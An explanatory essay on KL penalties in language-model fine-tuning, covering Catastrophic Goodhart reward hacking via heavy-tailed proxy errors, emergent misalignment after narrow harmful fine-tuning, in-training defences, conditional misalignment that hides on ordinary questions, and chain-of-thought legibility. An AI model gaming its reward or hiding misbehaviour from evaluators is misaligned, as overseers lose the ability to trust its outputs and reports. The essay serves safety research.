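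In the tests, a reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the preferences, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. The predicted form fitted the results with an $R^2$ of 0.97 to 0.99. The team optimised by best-of-$n$ sampling and by reweighting sampled responses, not by reinforcement learning, so the figures aren't suitable as targets for a GRPO run. Real reward models also generalise from one response to similar ones, which the assumption of independent rewards rules out.

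### How rare, extreme errors defeat the penalty

The bound $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ relies on extreme scores being very rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show what can happen when they aren't. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.) A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-ax}$ with $a > 0$. The argument runs as follows:

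1. Write the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value of a response and $X$ is the error. Suppose the errors make $U$ heavy-tailed under the reference policy.
2. Pick a target gain $c$ and a high threshold $t$. Let $q_t$ be the small probability that a response from the reference scores above $t$.
3. Build a policy that gives such responses a total probability of $c/t$ and otherwise behaves like the reference.
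4. These responses each score more than $t$, so for large $t$ they raise the average proxy reward by at least about $\frac{c}{t} \times t = c$.
5. The KL divergence is at most about $\frac{c}{t}\log\frac{c/t}{q_t}$. With a heavy tail, $\log(1/q_t)$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence goes to zero as $t$ rises.
6. If $V$ is light-tailed, a vanishing divergence means that the average of $V$ can hardly change.

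Since $c$ can be any number, the proxy reward can rise without limit while the true value stays the same. The table gives the divergence, in nats, needed to gain at least 10 points of proxy reward this way, for three kinds of tail.

| Threshold $t$ | Share of responses above it | Heavy tail, $q_t = t^{-3}$ | Exponential tail, $q_t = e^{-t}$ | Normal tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10 | 1.06 | 9.7 | 500 |
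| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 | 5,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0024 | 10.0 | 500,000 |

In the bottom row, the heavy-tailed policy gains about 15 points of proxy reward. If $V$ is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, its average can change by at most 0.07 at a divergence of 0.0024.

Kwa and colleagues extend the proof to language models. The finished text determines the reward, so some set of next-token probabilities produces exactly the distribution in step 3. The formula for the KL-penalised optimum also fails when the reward has a heavy tail, because the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ under the reference is then infinite, and no positive $\beta$ gives a finite optimum.

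The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. In practice, a policy can only learn from an extreme response if it samples one. GRPO's division by the standard deviation is another obstacle, because a response that scores far above seven equal ones gets the same advantage whether the difference is 10 points or a million.

A bounded reward, such as a program's verdict of right or wrong, also rules out this failure, although the tampering example shows that a model can still exploit one. Clipping an unbounded reward can distort it. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose clipped reward would no longer reflect the full size of huge gains and losses.

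For light-tailed errors, they prove that weakening the penalty raises the true value $V$ without limit, provided that $V$ has no upper limit and the error $X$ is independent of it. This is because the optimum multiplies each response's probability by $e^{U/\beta} = e^{V/\beta}e^{X/\beta}$, and under independence the factor $e^{X/\beta}$ does not affect the distribution of $V$.

But real errors probably depend on quality, and an error that averages zero at every level of quality isn't enough to ensure that the highest-scoring responses are good. Suppose $V$ is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model makes errors with a standard deviation of 2 on responses where $V$ is between −1 and 1, and none elsewhere. The responses with the highest proxy scores are then nearly all mediocre ones with large positive errors, and their average true value approaches zero. The team also uses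 some form of dependence to explain why Gao's gold scores fell even though the reward models the team tested seemed light-tailed.

Those tests covered two open reward models. Starling 7B's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, but its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. The team also searched for strings with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring string in 1% of responses would have produced a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03, so the team found nothing like the policies in the theorem. However, the search covered only a tiny part of the possible strings, and light tails in the total reward suggest, but do not prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

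Aouad and colleagues obtained a good fit with a model of normally distributed rewards, which supports the same conclusion. For the reward models examined so far, heavy tails look like a possible cause of reward hacking, but not the usual one.

A weight penalty would not obviously prevent rare extreme responses. A policy may need only a small change in its weights to give an extreme response once in 10,000 attempts, and an L2 penalty does not depend on which responses that change affects.

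### Bad advice on one topic, bad behaviour on many

A model can also learn the intended behaviour and apply it too widely. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Turner, Soligo and colleagues built new narrowly harmful datasets to study it in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. They note that experts surveyed before the original result was published found it highly unexpected.

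In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Turner and Soligo (2025) fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. To find out why it hadn't learned only to give bad medical advice, they forced a model to learn that behaviour alone.

Mixing in good advice on other topics didn't produce a model that gave bad medical advice without also being broadly misaligned. The model still became broadly misaligned when one example in six was bad. With enough good advice to reduce misalignment on general questions to 0%, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

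A KL penalty on other topics did work. The team had GPT-4o write good and bad answers to similar questions in fields such as finance, and penalised the divergence from the original chat model on this text. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. (Training for many passes on a handful of examples could also produce a narrow model, but with much less bad advice and, in some cases, every misaligned answer in Mandarin.)

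The researchers compared narrow and general solutions for three kinds of small addition to one layer: a single vector added to the activations, a rank-1 LoRA adapter and a rank-32 LoRA adapter. The general solution consistently reached a lower training loss, typically with a smaller parameter norm. Its loss also rose more slowly when they added noise. When they removed the KL penalty from a narrow model and continued training, the model became generally misaligned.

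This is a case in which the two penalties favour different solutions. Let $L$ be the training loss and $\Delta$ the change in the weights, with subscripts $g$ for general and $n$ for narrow. If $L_g < L_n$ and $\|\Delta_g\| < \|\Delta_n\|$, then

$$L_g + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\Delta_g\|^2 \;<\; L_n + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\Delta_n\|^2$$

for every $\lambda \ge 0$. Making the weight penalty stronger only increases the preference for the general solution. With a KL penalty, the narrow solution has the lower total when $\beta(K_g - K_n) > L_n - L_g$, where $K$ is the divergence on the penalised prompts. The general solution's KL was about twice as large, so a strong enough penalty reverses the preference.

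The doubling appeared on medical questions as well as general ones. The medical result is more surprising because the penalty covered only the other topics. It suggests that even a KL penalty on the training prompts would discourage the general solution to some extent.

The penalty has to be strong, though. Some models trained with weaker penalties gave no misaligned answers, but scaling up the learned change in their weights made them broadly misaligned. These models had learned the general behaviour, and the penalty had only kept it too weak to show. Stronger penalties didn't leave this hidden tendency.

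Surprisingly, a generally malicious model is better at predicting bad medical advice than a narrow one. In the comments on the post, one of the researchers suggests that this is because a narrow model has to recognise medical questions and has a high loss when it fails to. Suppose the general model always gives the right "bad" token a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. A narrow model that does the same 99% of the time, but gives the token a probability of 0.001 otherwise, has an average loss of 0.76. Another commenter objects that models are very good at telling whether a question is medical. The researcher's explanation is a hypothesis that the post doesn't test.

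All of this training was supervised. Reinforcement learning tends to keep a policy closer to its starting point, but we can't infer from that which solution would then have the smaller norm.

The wider phenomenon is also less settled than the clean comparison suggests:

- Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules and found no strong run that was better aligned in general at a similar or lower training loss. This fits the idea that the general solution is the easy one.
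- *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect highly sensitive to minor features of the data. A few good examples seemed to cure a model almost at once, but this was largely an artefact of how long the responses were.
- *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause as still contested, and cites evidence that measured rates shift substantially with the judge and the threshold.

### Defences compared during fine-tuning

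Unlike Turner and Soligo, a company that lets customers fine-tune its models doesn't know which behaviour it needs to contain, so it needs a defence that works on unknown data and still lets the model learn. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) compared several such defences in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with LoRA on four datasets of subtly harmful answers, about code, law, medicine and security. The KL penalty had a coefficient of 0.1 and applied to the training data, not to other topics.

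Among the other defences, LDIFS penalises the squared distance between the internal activations of the new and original models. The persona-vector method adds a direction associated with evil behaviour to the activations during training, so that training is less likely to build it into the weights. During training, an inoculation prompt describes the model as a malicious assistant. The last method mixes 5% harmless examples into the training data, chosen because misaligned models assign them a much lower probability than an aligned model does.

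The table shows results averaged over the four datasets. Bad answers within the training topic count as successful learning here, because they stand in for any unusual behaviour a customer might legitimately want.

| Defence | Misaligned, general questions | Misaligned, training topic | Incoherent, general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
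| LDIFS | 18.8% | 36.0% | 17.8% |
| Persona vector | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 34.6% | 14.0% |
| Selected harmless data | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |

The KL penalty cut broad misalignment by 90% to 92% on every dataset and gave the most coherent answers. It also cut the narrow behaviour that the training was meant to teach, though by less (31% to 62%). We would expect this selectivity from the doubled KL on medical questions. A model with 32 billion parameters showed a similar pattern.

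LDIFS had almost no effect at any strength tried, so penalising change somewhere inside the network is not enough. Each score comes from a single run graded by an automated judge, so small differences between the methods are unreliable.

The KL penalty's effect on harmless tasks varied a great deal. One task was algebra with the meanings of the operators swapped, so that a plus sign might mean division. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three swapped versions, while fine-tuning with the KL penalty stayed at 0% to 1%. But on questions in Faroese, none of which the original model could answer correctly, the score was slightly higher with the penalty (44.6%) than without it (41.6%).

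One possible explanation is that the original model was confident about the usual meaning of a plus sign but unsure about Faroese, and a KL penalty resists change most where that model is confident. But the coefficient alone doesn't explain a complete failure. If the original model gives the newly correct token a probability of 1 in 10,000, the stated loss is lowest when the new model gives it about 0.9, for either direction of KL. Something else, such as how the code scales the two terms, may have made the penalty stronger than the coefficient suggests.

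Kaczér and colleagues also ran GRPO with a 3-billion-parameter model on school maths problems, with three random seeds. Accuracy on 100 held-out problems was:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 66.3% |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 90.7% |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 87.7% |
| GRPO, β = 0.3 | 78.3% |
| GRPO, β = 1 | 61.3% |
| GRPO, strong persona vector | 38.3% |
| GRPO with 20% harmless data | 93.7% |

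This measures what the defences cost in reinforcement learning, but not whether they prevent misalignment there, because the maths problems don't cause any.

The supervised comparison doesn't test weight decay either. The listed settings include a decay of 0.01, but over roughly 340 steps at a learning rate of at most $10^{-4}$, this would shrink each LoRA factor by less than 0.04%. The misalignment of the undefended models is therefore little evidence about whether weight decay helps.

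Good results on ordinary questions may also overstate how well a defence works. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that after interventions such as inoculation prompts or later training on harmless data, models can seem aligned on ordinary questions and still misbehave when a question resembles the harmful training data. A model trained with a KL penalty would also need to be tested on questions that resemble the harmful training data.

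### Readable reasoning

Developers read a model's chain of thought partly to find out how it reached an answer, so they have reason to keep it in ordinary language. A KL penalty should help if the reference model's output is readable. A nonsense token with a one-in-a-million probability under the reference model adds 13.8 nats to the response's total divergence. With $\beta = 0.001$, 100 such tokens would add a penalty of 1.4, more than the full reward for a right answer.

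*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* mostly examined the reverse case. It used GRPO to train 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with KL coefficients from −0.1 to 0.1. A negative coefficient rewards the model for moving away from the reference model.

With negative coefficients, the models often kept solving the problems in clear language and then added long runs of punctuation or random tokens. This is an easy way to increase the divergence, because text after the solution doesn't interfere with it. When asked about the strange tokens, the models restated the solution and gave no meaningful explanation. The researchers found no sign that the tokens carried hidden reasoning.

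Sampling temperature strongly affected readability. At a temperature of 0.3, models trained with coefficients such as −0.05 often still produced fully readable text after two passes through the data. A model that rarely samples unlikely tokens gives training few chances to reward them.

The results show that rewarding divergence can make the text around the reasoning unreadable, but they don't establish that penalising divergence keeps reasoning readable. The comparison across coefficients measured accuracy and how often the model used the word "determine", a rough test of whether it could control its wording when asked. Applying the KL term in both the reward and the loss gave slightly higher accuracy but less control over wording than applying it in the loss alone.

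The runs were also short and used small models. One commenter expected models trained for longer to start making some use of the nonsense tokens just because they were there. If so, a penalty that kept these tokens rare from the start would matter more than it appears to in these runs.
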